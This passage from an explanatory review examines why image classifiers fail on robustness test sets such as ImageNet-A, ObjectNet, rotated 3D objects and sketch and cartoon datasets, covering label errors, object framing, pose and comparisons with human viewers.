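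But 324 tries are a great many. The chance that a random guess among 200 classes is wrong is 199/200, so the chance that at least one of 324 independent guesses is right is

1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 1 − 0.197 ≈ 80%

That is more than ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32 achieved. Taesiri and colleagues give the chance level as 100 percent, which is too high but leads to the same conclusion. The comparison slightly disadvantages the networks, because their answers to overlapping crops are far from independent, so a network that repeats one mistake gets few real chances to be right. Still, one correct answer in so many tries is poor evidence that a network can recognise the object.

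*Hard or Mislabeled?* confirms this by testing the standard on wrong labels. It applies the 324 crops to ordinary ImageNet photographs whose official labels ResNet-50 had failed to predict. At least one crop produced the official label for 90 percent of the correctly labeled photographs and 78 percent of the mislabeled ones. In the mislabeled photographs, the crop presumably showed something that looked like the labeled object.

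A better test allows only one answer per photograph. Taesiri and colleagues ran each network on 134 to 191 magnified crops of each photograph, recorded each class's highest confidence across the crops, and took the class with the highest value as the answer. They had chosen the crops using ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the method was not tuned to ImageNet-A.

| Network | ImageNet-A, standard crop | ImageNet-A, magnified crops | ImageNet, standard crop | ImageNet, magnified crops |
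| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 4.65% | 56.16% | 54.74% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.37% | 11.68% | 69.45% | 68.45% |
| VGG-16 | 2.69% | 11.55% | 71.37% | 69.60% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 24.69% | 75.75% | 74.35% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 71.28% | 76.57% | 75.03% | 70.01% |

None of these networks had been used to select the photographs, and all of them did better on ImageNet-A and slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet. The method also helped networks with stronger training. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe went from 16.62 to 29.65 percent.

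The original ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.21 to 16.11 percent. It also rose without magnification, to 2.79 percent on shrunken versions and 3.04 percent on crops at the usual scale. So 2 or 3 points of its gain probably come from the selection, and the rest comes from the magnification.

The results also suggest that framing doesn't explain most of the progress in classifiers, because newer networks are much better at recognising an object even when every network gets help in finding it. With the same method, AlexNet reached less than 5 percent and ViT-B/32 nearly 25 percent. With hand-drawn crops, the best EfficientNet still scored about 34 points higher than ResNet-50.

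### The object is usually in the middle

Magnification works partly because of where the objects are in the image. For each of nine grid positions, Taesiri and colleagues measured how often a network classified at least one magnification correctly. This rate was higher at the centre than at the worst position by about 25 percentage points in ImageNet-A and about 23 in ObjectNet, but only by about 1 to 5 in the other datasets.

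A network can exploit this without any search. Enlarging each photograph and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09 to 14.58 percent. The photographs were selected using ResNet-50, so this figure exaggerates the effect, but other networks trained on ImageNet also improved as the centre was magnified.

In ObjectNet, the bias comes partly from long, narrow smartphone pictures, and the workers who took them were told to keep the object near the centre. In ImageNet-A, the bias probably arises because people who photograph a dragonfly or a lizard from a distance tend to point the camera at it.

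A new method could therefore score higher on either test because it has learned to focus on the center of the image, without getting any better at recognizing unusual objects. ViT-B/32 with magnified crops scores about the same as a vision transformer that other researchers modified for robustness, which reached 24.1 percent. Researchers can check whether this focus explains a gain by reporting accuracy with and without magnification.

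### Wrong labels and second objects

Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes are really wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two AI models agreed that 4.0 percent of the photographs were mislabelled, but the true share is probably higher. One person labelled 200 of the same photographs without seeing the models' answers, reached a decision on 140, and found 14 wrong labels, or 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 16 percent. The models had caught only one of those 14.

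The share of wrong labels may be higher than 10 percent, because the same person overlooked 29 percent of the wrong labels on photographs with known answers. Correcting for this gives about 14 percent. The other 60 photographs were too unclear to decide, so the rate could range from 7 percent if all their labels were right to 37 percent if all were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also cites an earlier analysis of cases where two strong models agreed, which put the rate at 5.8 percent or more.

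This is close to the rate of wrong labels in ImageNet itself. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs and found about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. In the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses, 6.5 percent were wrong.

An experiment in *Hard or Mislabeled?* suggests how much the selection by hand helped. It applied an approximate version of the ResNet-50 filter, without the hand selection, to ordinary photographs from those 200 classes, and 24.1 percent of the photographs that passed the filter had wrong labels.

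Extra objects in a photograph matter less in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, because ImageNet-A's makers screened for them. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several classes in a third of ImageNet's validation photographs. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the mistakes of 962 models and found that up to 60 percent of a model's apparent errors were correct labels for something in the picture. Many of the remaining errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a cornet and a French horn.

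ImageNet-A does contain a few photographs with second objects. The volunteers who cropped the photographs left out 127 of the 7,500, or 1.7 percent, because the photographs showed objects from different classes or because nobody could find the named object. One showed a pug and a Rottweiler. Another was labeled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance, and in a third the supposed cucumber slices were eyeshades. The volunteers were not checking every label, so the 1.7 percent is not an estimate of the error rate.

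More of these photographs are cluttered than have a second correct answer. Taesiri and colleagues used a detector that covers 1,203 types of everyday objects and found more objects per photograph in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. Most of the extra objects are not correct answers, but they can still mislead a network. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may choose a class that looks like one of these objects.

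### How much is finding, and how much is recognising?

Hand-drawn crops give the best estimate of how much of the gap comes from failing to find the object, because they show exactly where it is. If people score about 90 percent on ImageNet-A, ResNeXt-101 trails them by 84 points, and cropping recovers 29 of those points. EfficientNet-B7 trails by 45 points with AdvProp and 52 without it, and cropping recovers 15 and 11 points respectively. For these networks, failure to find the object therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the gap, and most of the rest is failure to recognise the object even after it has been located.

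The true share of errors caused by failing to find the object could be somewhat higher. A tight crop removes useful context along with the distractions, and networks trained on whole scenes do worse without it. Enlarging a tiny, blurred animal also doesn't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Some photographs are mislabeled too, so a network can identify the cropped object correctly and still be marked wrong. These problems probably don't reverse the result, because even the best of these networks still got 40 percent of the cropped photographs wrong.

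The balance also depends on the network. CLIP gained about 5 points from magnified crops but 7 from ten standard crops, so it may have benefited from seeing several views of the same picture. Its accuracy fell when Taesiri and colleagues magnified only the centre, and also when they shrank the picture. They suggest that CLIP may already do something like zooming internally, or that it may need some background to recognise an object. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but poor framing explains little of CLIP's remaining error on these photographs.

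## What happens when household objects are photographed in unusual poses and places?

ImageNet-A's photographs differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, including clutter, object size, lighting and pose, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a given mistake. With ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues tried to make the causes easier to identify by deciding in advance what would vary. They borrowed the idea from the controls that scientists use in experiments to rule out other explanations for a result. For example, if plates nearly always appear in kitchens, the kitchen is a spurious cue for plates, and choosing the room at random makes that cue useless.

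### Collecting the photographs

The group started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing to workers, and another 52 that were too rare. That left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk photographed the objects at home with their phones. For each photograph, a program chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.

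The phone showed workers how to rotate a chair by displaying a rectangular prism with labelled faces, such as the front and top of the chair. The group used a prism rather than an example chair because workers might have looked for a chair similar to the example. An animation turned the prism from a common position to the required one, and the prism then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

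The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the group kept 50,000. Nearly a quarter of the photographs showed a screen, because workers who didn't own an object had photographed a picture of it. Another fifth came from shared workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. Reviewers removed a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would not favour objects that people recognise easily.

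The controls are incomplete. Workers could not photograph anything very large, fragile or fixed to a wall. Some objects are hard to balance in odd positions, so pose still depends partly on class. The instructions also didn't specify where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the background should be.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on its photographs. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove before testing. Anyone who finds a photograph with this border in a training set will know that it came from ObjectNet.

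### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap did not shrink. In a 2019 interview, the researchers said they had expected models to do worse than people, but not by so much.

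Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 correctly classified 60 to 80 percent of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5 percent of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

The human score of about 95 percent comes from a pilot study in which people said which objects were present in a scene. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, points out that this task differs from naming a single isolated object, so the score is only a rough comparison for the classifiers.

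Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their ban on training. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some of the photographs and tested it on others:

| Training photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Eight images per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points on 11 other datasets, compared with 10 points here. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the controls rather than a superficial quality of the photographs.

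The comparison is not quite fair, because the ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 classes, so a few more examples could improve it less. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the network's features unchanged. Still, the result suggests that the features ResNet-152 learned from ImageNet are poorly suited to these photographs, since even 64 examples per class raised accuracy to only 50 percent.

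### How much does each control matter?

To measure each control's effect, Barbu and colleagues compared its best and worst conditions. They report gaps of about 15 points between backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints.

The method used to calculate these figures inflates them. For each class, the group ranked the conditions by accuracy, then averaged the best condition of every class, the second best of every class, and so on. The best room might be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for pillows. This allows for effects that differ between classes, but one room will have the highest accuracy by chance even if rooms make no difference.

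A rough calculation, which is not in the ObjectNet paper, gives the size of this chance gap. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. If ResNet-152's accuracy is 29 percent in every room, the standard error of the accuracy measured in one room is

√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points

The highest and lowest of four such measurements differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is

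2.06 × 7.2 ≈ 15 points

This estimate is as large as the published gap between backgrounds, but it is somewhat high because it treats every class as equally difficult, and luck affects accuracy less in classes where the network is nearly always wrong. If accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance gap falls to about 13 points. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't remove the chance gap, because luck influences which room counts as best in each class.

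The same calculation for the three viewpoints, with about 53 photographs each, gives a gap of 9 to 11 points by chance alone. The published gap is 15 points, so viewpoint probably matters. The calculation for rotations depends on how the group combined them. A class has only about three photographs for each of the 50 rotations, so ranking all 50 separately would produce a gap far above 20 points by chance.

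Rooms may still have some effect. A real difference of 5 points between the best and worst room would raise the expected gap by only about a point, which would be hard to notice. A better test would use half the photographs to choose the best and worst room for each class, and the other half to measure the gap between them.

Barbu and colleagues add that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if they keep only the better-performing conditions. Choosing the conditions after seeing the results inflates this figure too. This problem doesn't affect the overall drop of 40 to 45 points, which doesn't depend on any ranking, but it makes the breakdown weak evidence about how much of the drop comes from pose or place.

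### Is clutter part of the problem?

Borji argued that the original test had confused two tasks, finding the right object and naming it. ObjectNet's photographs often show several things, so a classifier has to do both, whereas ImageNet's more often show one object close up. He drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 classes that the two datasets share, and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

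Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27 to 70 percent. But Borji's code produced lower scores on whole photographs than Barbu and colleagues had published, and compared with their scores the gain was only 10 to 15 points. He calculated that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published scores, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He agrees that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet for classifiers.

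Some of the remaining gap has little to do with pose. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, a fan blurred by its own motion, objects half covered by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that people could identify only by reading it. Some classes, such as "envelope" and "letter", are also easy to confuse.

Barbu and colleagues described many of ObjectNet's backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reported that ObjectNet is not significantly harder than ImageNet for people, although it lacks ImageNet's biases. The paper added that CLIP and a similar model, LiT, had already narrowed the gap significantly.

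The experiment with people doesn't answer Borji's objection, because it used photographs cropped to the object and so did not measure the effect of clutter. Even with whole photographs, people might easily ignore clutter that distracts a network. Borji's results with boxes suggest that a substantial part of the original drop came from difficulty finding the object, as with ImageNet-A, and that much of the rest came from difficulty recognising it.

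### Turning an object and changing nothing else

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of pose, because a program can turn an object while keeping the lighting and background the same. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. When the objects were shown from common views, the Inception-v3 network classified 83 percent of the computer-generated pictures correctly, slightly more than its 77 percent on ImageNet photographs.

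The group then placed each object in random poses. For the median object, the network was right 3 percent of the time. It used 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels across the 30 objects.

The program varied the object's position and its distance from the camera as well as its orientation, so the 97 percent failure rate is not the share of orientations that fool the network. Many pictures showed a small or distant object, and most of the correct answers came from pictures where the object was close.

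A second experiment changed one setting at a time. It started from 100 random poses per object that the network had classified correctly, and tried 100 random values for each setting. Changing only the rotation around one axis caused an error in 69 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the axis. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Because the starting poses were random, many of them may already have been close to poses the network got wrong. An upright bus seen from the front could probably be rotated further before the network misclassified it.

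Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of them and ResNet-50 99.4 percent. AlexNet's result is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7 percent of the random poses. The wrong labels are more informative, since ResNet-50 gave exactly the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7 percent of cases, far more often than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

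Training on the difficult poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error rate fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent on those 30 objects, but only from 99.8 to 89.2 percent on seven new objects from known classes. The network had apparently learned what those particular objects look like from all sides, but little about how buses or chairs in general look when turned. Thirty objects is a very small training set, though, and Alcorn and colleagues say that many more might help.

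### Which rotations are hardest?

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 17 objects, including a forklift, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They rotated each object around three axes in steps of two degrees, keeping its size and position fixed. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90 percent of the time when upright.

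Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower for objects in unusual poses than for upright ones. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the best network, an EfficientNet trained partly on 300 million images, to 45.5 points for the worst. Networks pretrained on more images generally did better. The best network recognised the forklift in every orientation but mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine.

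The angle of rotation mattered more than the axis. All the networks did worst at around 90 degrees. Most did only slightly worse when the rotation showed a new side of the object than when the object turned like a clock hand, which keeps the same side in view.

Weaker networks did better when only the object was turned, against an upright background, presumably because they could still use the background. The best networks did better when the whole picture was turned. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upright scene and an overturned object lowered the best networks' accuracy.

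Difficulties also combined. Turning an object around all three axes at once cost the networks a further 6 to 16.5 points, and shrinking it as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when turned and shrunk) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when shrunk)

A network that is right 80 percent of the time on turned objects and 70 percent of the time on shrunken ones should therefore be right about 56 percent of the time on objects that are both. By this rule, a photograph that is slightly unusual in five or six ways could be very hard to classify, even though the network usually classifies objects correctly when they are unusual in only one of those ways.

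The effect was smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, but four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. People walking around a bench see it from all sides but never upside down, so the videos contain fewer extreme poses than the computer-generated pictures.

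### People and networks on the same pictures

Some poses hide the features that identify an object. A hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides its head looks like any other shark, so a person would misidentify it too. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

The experiment used 51 objects, shown upright or turned, without a background. Viewers chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed each picture to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the test with unlimited time and took about two seconds per picture.

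| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

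SigLIP is a successor to CLIP, and the other named models are vision-language models. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50 percent partly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

The choice of pictures put the classifiers at a disadvantage. An EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the turned pictures, and for these the wrong option was the label it had given. The five classifiers got 54 percent of them right. They also trailed people on the turned pictures chosen because the EfficientNet, a similar network, had classified them correctly. The classifiers got 80 percent of those right, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

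People given 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues compared mistakes with a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 79 percent, κ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

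All the classifiers mistook a turned stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People who saw the image for 40 milliseconds had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers could use the fine surface pattern. These explanations are speculative because the experiment didn't vary texture and structure separately.

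It is also unclear why people need the extra time. The classifiers process every picture in a single pass of fixed length, whereas in the brain, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the flickering squares may interrupt this exchange. People may also gather more evidence the longer they look. The time limit can determine whether people or classifiers score higher. Ollikka and colleagues point out that when Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks were closing the gap with people on distorted images, the people had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds.

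### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

If people need longer to recognize harder pictures, viewing time can measure how hard a picture is without using a model. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty this way for 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped to the object. Seven workers saw each photograph at each of six durations (17, 50, 100, 150 and 250 milliseconds, and 10 seconds) and then chose its class from 50 options. A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most of the workers chose the correct class.

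People found the two datasets about equally hard, and most photographs in both were easy for them. ObjectNet's extra difficulty for networks therefore doesn't come from objects that people also find hard to recognise.

This is a little surprising, because turning objects clearly slowed people down in the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues. Perhaps many household objects, such as a roll of tape, look familiar from most sides. ImageNet photographs are also difficult in other ways, which may offset the advantage of their more usual poses.

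Mayo and colleagues also used viewing time to study how networks improve. The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was wider on hard photographs than on easy ones. In most families of models, the larger versions narrowed the gap on easy photographs but hardly at all on hard ones. CLIP was the exception and narrowed it on both. In a supervised laboratory version of the experiment, people were nearly perfect even on the hardest photographs when they had 10 seconds to look.

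The measure is little help in explaining why a photograph is hard. Photographs that took people longer often had poor light, partly hidden objects or unusual examples of the class. But the researchers found no correlation between viewing times and existing labels for pose, lighting and similar properties of the ImageNet photographs. The photographs that took people longer were also harder for a ResNet-50, which learned them later in training and could be fooled by smaller adversarial changes to their pixels.

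### Newer models

Ollikka and colleagues tested models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. Gemini's result shows that a model can name rotated objects about as well as people can, at least when it has only two options and the pictures have no background. We don't know why Gemini did so well. It may have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on pictures of these very objects, since the 3D models of them were available online. Changing the prompt made a small difference on the pictures that had fooled the EfficientNet, lowering Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 percent and raising GPT-4o's from 76 to 78 percent.

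Recent work on viewpoint has often examined harder tasks than naming objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well image encoders match different views of objects such as sinks and coat racks. Performance typically fell as the viewpoint moved further from the reference view, and sharply for SigLIP 2 at extreme viewpoints.

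Vision-language models also have trouble working out how a camera has moved between two pictures. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), the best model did worse than SIFT, a much older method that matches small patches between the two pictures. People did better when the camera moved further, because they could use the layout of the whole scene, but the models often scored below chance. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that open and proprietary models struggle to combine several views of a scene, for example to recognise that two pictures show the same object or contradict each other.

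A model could fail all of these tasks and still name an overturned chair correctly, because naming requires only that the chair look enough like a chair. Given Gemini's scores in 2024, the leading models of 2026 can probably name most isolated objects in odd poses, but the newer results suggest that they cannot reliably tell how an object or a room looks from another side.

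## Can models trained on photographs recognise sketches, paintings and cartoons?

A line drawing of a dog has no fur and usually no colour or background, but people recognise it easily. In experiments published in 1988, Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju showed people common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either as colour photographs or as simple line drawings of the objects' main parts. On average, people recognised the drawings as quickly and accurately as the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study as a reason to test networks on renditions, and add that some other primates can recognise shapes in line drawings.

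Biederman and Ju used clean drawings of single, familiar objects, so their study is weaker evidence about doodles or cartoons. Their participants had also seen drawings all their lives and might have learned to interpret them.

An earlier study by Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks (1962) bears on that second doubt. They studied a child who had seen almost no pictures by the age of 19 months and had not been taught what pictures show. The child had learned the names of things from solid objects and toys, and could then name them in both line drawings and photographs. The study covered only one child, who had seen a few pictures by accident, and some of the toys were themselves renditions, since a toy car is a simplified car. Still, the result suggests that people don't need lessons in drawings to recognise them, so it is reasonable to ask whether a network trained on photographs can recognise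 them too.

### How researchers collected the renditions

PACS, the smallest of the four main test sets, is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built it from two collections of sketches, a collection of photographs and Google Images. They kept the seven classes that all four sources covered (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), which gave 9,991 images. Researchers usually train a network on three of the styles and test it on the fourth, so a network tested on sketches has been trained on paintings and cartoons as well as photos.

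DomainNet is far larger, with about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected images for five of the styles by entering a class and a style, such as "aeroplane painting", into several image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking the results, and an image stayed in the set only if two of them accepted it. This left 423,500 of the original 1.2 million images. The sixth style consists of 172,500 drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which people draw a named object within a time limit while a program guesses what it is.

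Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and accepting only black-and-white results (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*). They started with 100 images per class and removed by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some of the images are not independent tests.

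For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 classes that people often depict and rarely confuse. They included strawberries, for example, because pictures of strawberries are easier to find than pictures of radiators. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that matched each search, such as real cartoons of lighthouses for "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one valid label. The group also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

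### Results on ImageNet-R

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K misclassified 7.9 percent of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9 percent of the renditions. This is far better than guessing, so the network had learned something that carries over to renditions, but much less than people's performance would suggest is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues then tried larger networks and different training:

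| Network and training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on 14 million labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |
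| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 6.2% | 57.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% |

Larger networks did better, and so did networks trained on heavily altered pictures. Combining the two brought the error rate below 50 percent.

The methods that help with renditions differ from those that help with ImageNet-A. Pretraining on 14 million images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 9 points but reduced its error on renditions by only about 1 point. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by almost 11 points but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only to 3.9 percent. Renditions and hard photographs therefore seem to be largely separate problems.

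A smaller difference between the error rates on photographs and renditions does not always mean progress. Training against pixel attacks narrowed the difference from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the network became much worse at photographs. Its error on renditions also rose, to 68.6 percent.

### How DeepAugment works

DeepAugment uses networks that take in a picture and output a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues used two, one built to increase a picture's resolution and the other to compress and restore pictures. The output normally looks almost the same as the input.

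The group damaged these networks while they processed the ImageNet training photographs. A program randomly set some weights to zero, reversed their signs or rearranged them, and altered the signals passing between layers in similar ways. The output pictures had strange colours, smears and patterns, but the object usually remained recognisable, so each picture could keep its original label. The two networks each produced a distorted copy of the training set, and the group trained the classifier on these copies and the original photographs together.

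None of this requires an artist's style or any drawings. It doesn't even require a trained network. In a variant called Noise2Net, the program generates a new network with random weights for every batch of pictures. The network consists of four blocks, each of which computes

output = x + ε · f(x)

where x is the block's input, f is the random part and ε is a number between 0.375 and 0.75 that sets the strength of the distortion. Because each block adds its distortion to x instead of replacing x, much of the original picture survives. A ResNet-50 trained with Noise2Net alone had an error rate of 57.6 percent on ImageNet-R, about the same as with the two damaged networks.

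Hendrycks and colleagues think these distortions help because they disrupt surface texture, which ordinary networks rely on heavily and renditions often lack. That would fit the small benefit from speckle noise, which alters individual pixels but leaves larger patterns in place.

### Which styles are hardest?

Hendrycks and colleagues report one score for all the styles in ImageNet-R, so their results don't show whether models recognise toys more easily than tattoos or origami. A toy or a sculpture has the shading and depth of a solid object, so models might recognise it more easily than a drawing.

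DomainNet allows a comparison by style. Peng and colleagues trained the AlexNet network on photographs and tested it on each of the other styles. They also trained it on each style separately and tested it on new images in that same style:

| Style of the test images | Accuracy after training on photographs | Accuracy after training on the same style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 72.8% | 72.8% |
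| Clip art | 36.9% | 65.5% |
| Paintings | 33.9% | 57.6% |
| Sketches | 23.1% | 56.3% |
| Infographics | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Quick drawings | 4.9% | 68.0% |

The network trained on photographs recognised clip art and paintings best, probably because they usually have colour and filled-in surfaces. It did worse on sketches and recognised almost no quick drawings.

The last column shows that infographics were hard even for a network trained on them, perhaps because they mix the object with text and diagrams. A network trained on quick drawings could recognise most of them, so the drawings contain enough information to identify most of the objects, but a network trained only on photographs can't use it. Part of this difference may come from the amount of training data, since DomainNet has 500 quick drawings per class but only about 150 infographics.

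Peng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their dataset mainly to its large number of classes. That can't explain the result for quick drawings, because both networks had to choose among the same 345 classes.

Drawings cannot be treated as a single style. AlexNet trained on sketches was right on 30.8 percent of photographs but only 11.8 percent of quick drawings. A larger network trained on all five of the other styles reached only 13.3 percent on quick drawings. This is partly because the quick drawings come from a game in which a drawing ends as soon as the program guesses correctly or time runs out. Many are therefore unfinished, and some may be little more than a symbol that players have settled on for the object.

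PACS gives a similar ranking. AlexNet was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. It scored 87.7 percent on photographs, 63.3 percent on paintings, 63.1 percent on cartoons and 54.1 percent on sketches. Its pretraining gave it an advantage on photographs. The sketch score is poor for a test with only seven classes. Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only style in PACS without colour, so a network trained on the other three can learn to rely on colour, which is then missing from the test images.

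On ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 12.0 percent, compared with about 56 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was matching small parts of the drawings. To discourage this, they added a simple second classifier that predicts the label from the features at one place in the picture. They trained AlexNet to classify whole pictures correctly while making the second classifier fail, so that AlexNet had to combine evidence from several places.

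Accuracy rose only slightly, to 13.1 percent. The retrained network got 1,617 sketches right that the original got wrong, but it got 1,098 wrong that the original got right. Some of the corrected mistakes fit the researchers' suspicion. The original AlexNet had labelled a stethoscope "hook", a tricycle "safety pin" and an Afghan hound "swab" (a mop). But the retrained network also made new mistakes, such as labelling keyboards as crossword puzzles. Two of those keyboards had missing keys. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

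Sketches also provide fewer details for telling apart classes with similar shapes. *SketchTransfer* (2019) gives the example of cats and dogs, whose only clear difference in many sketches is their ears. A photograph would also show the fur, the muzzle and the eyes, so a network that misses the ears can still identify the animal correctly.

### Photographs among the renditions

Some images in these test sets are in the wrong style. A search for "lighthouse painting" can return a photograph of a lighthouse, and annotators checking for lighthouses may accept it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 1,000 images from each set by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it mixed the two.

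| Test set | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 119 | 859 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 14 | 937 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 19 | 933 |
| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 34 | 942 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 104 | 795 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 146 | 720 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The problem runs in the other direction too, since 111 of 1,000 DomainNet "photographs" were renditions.

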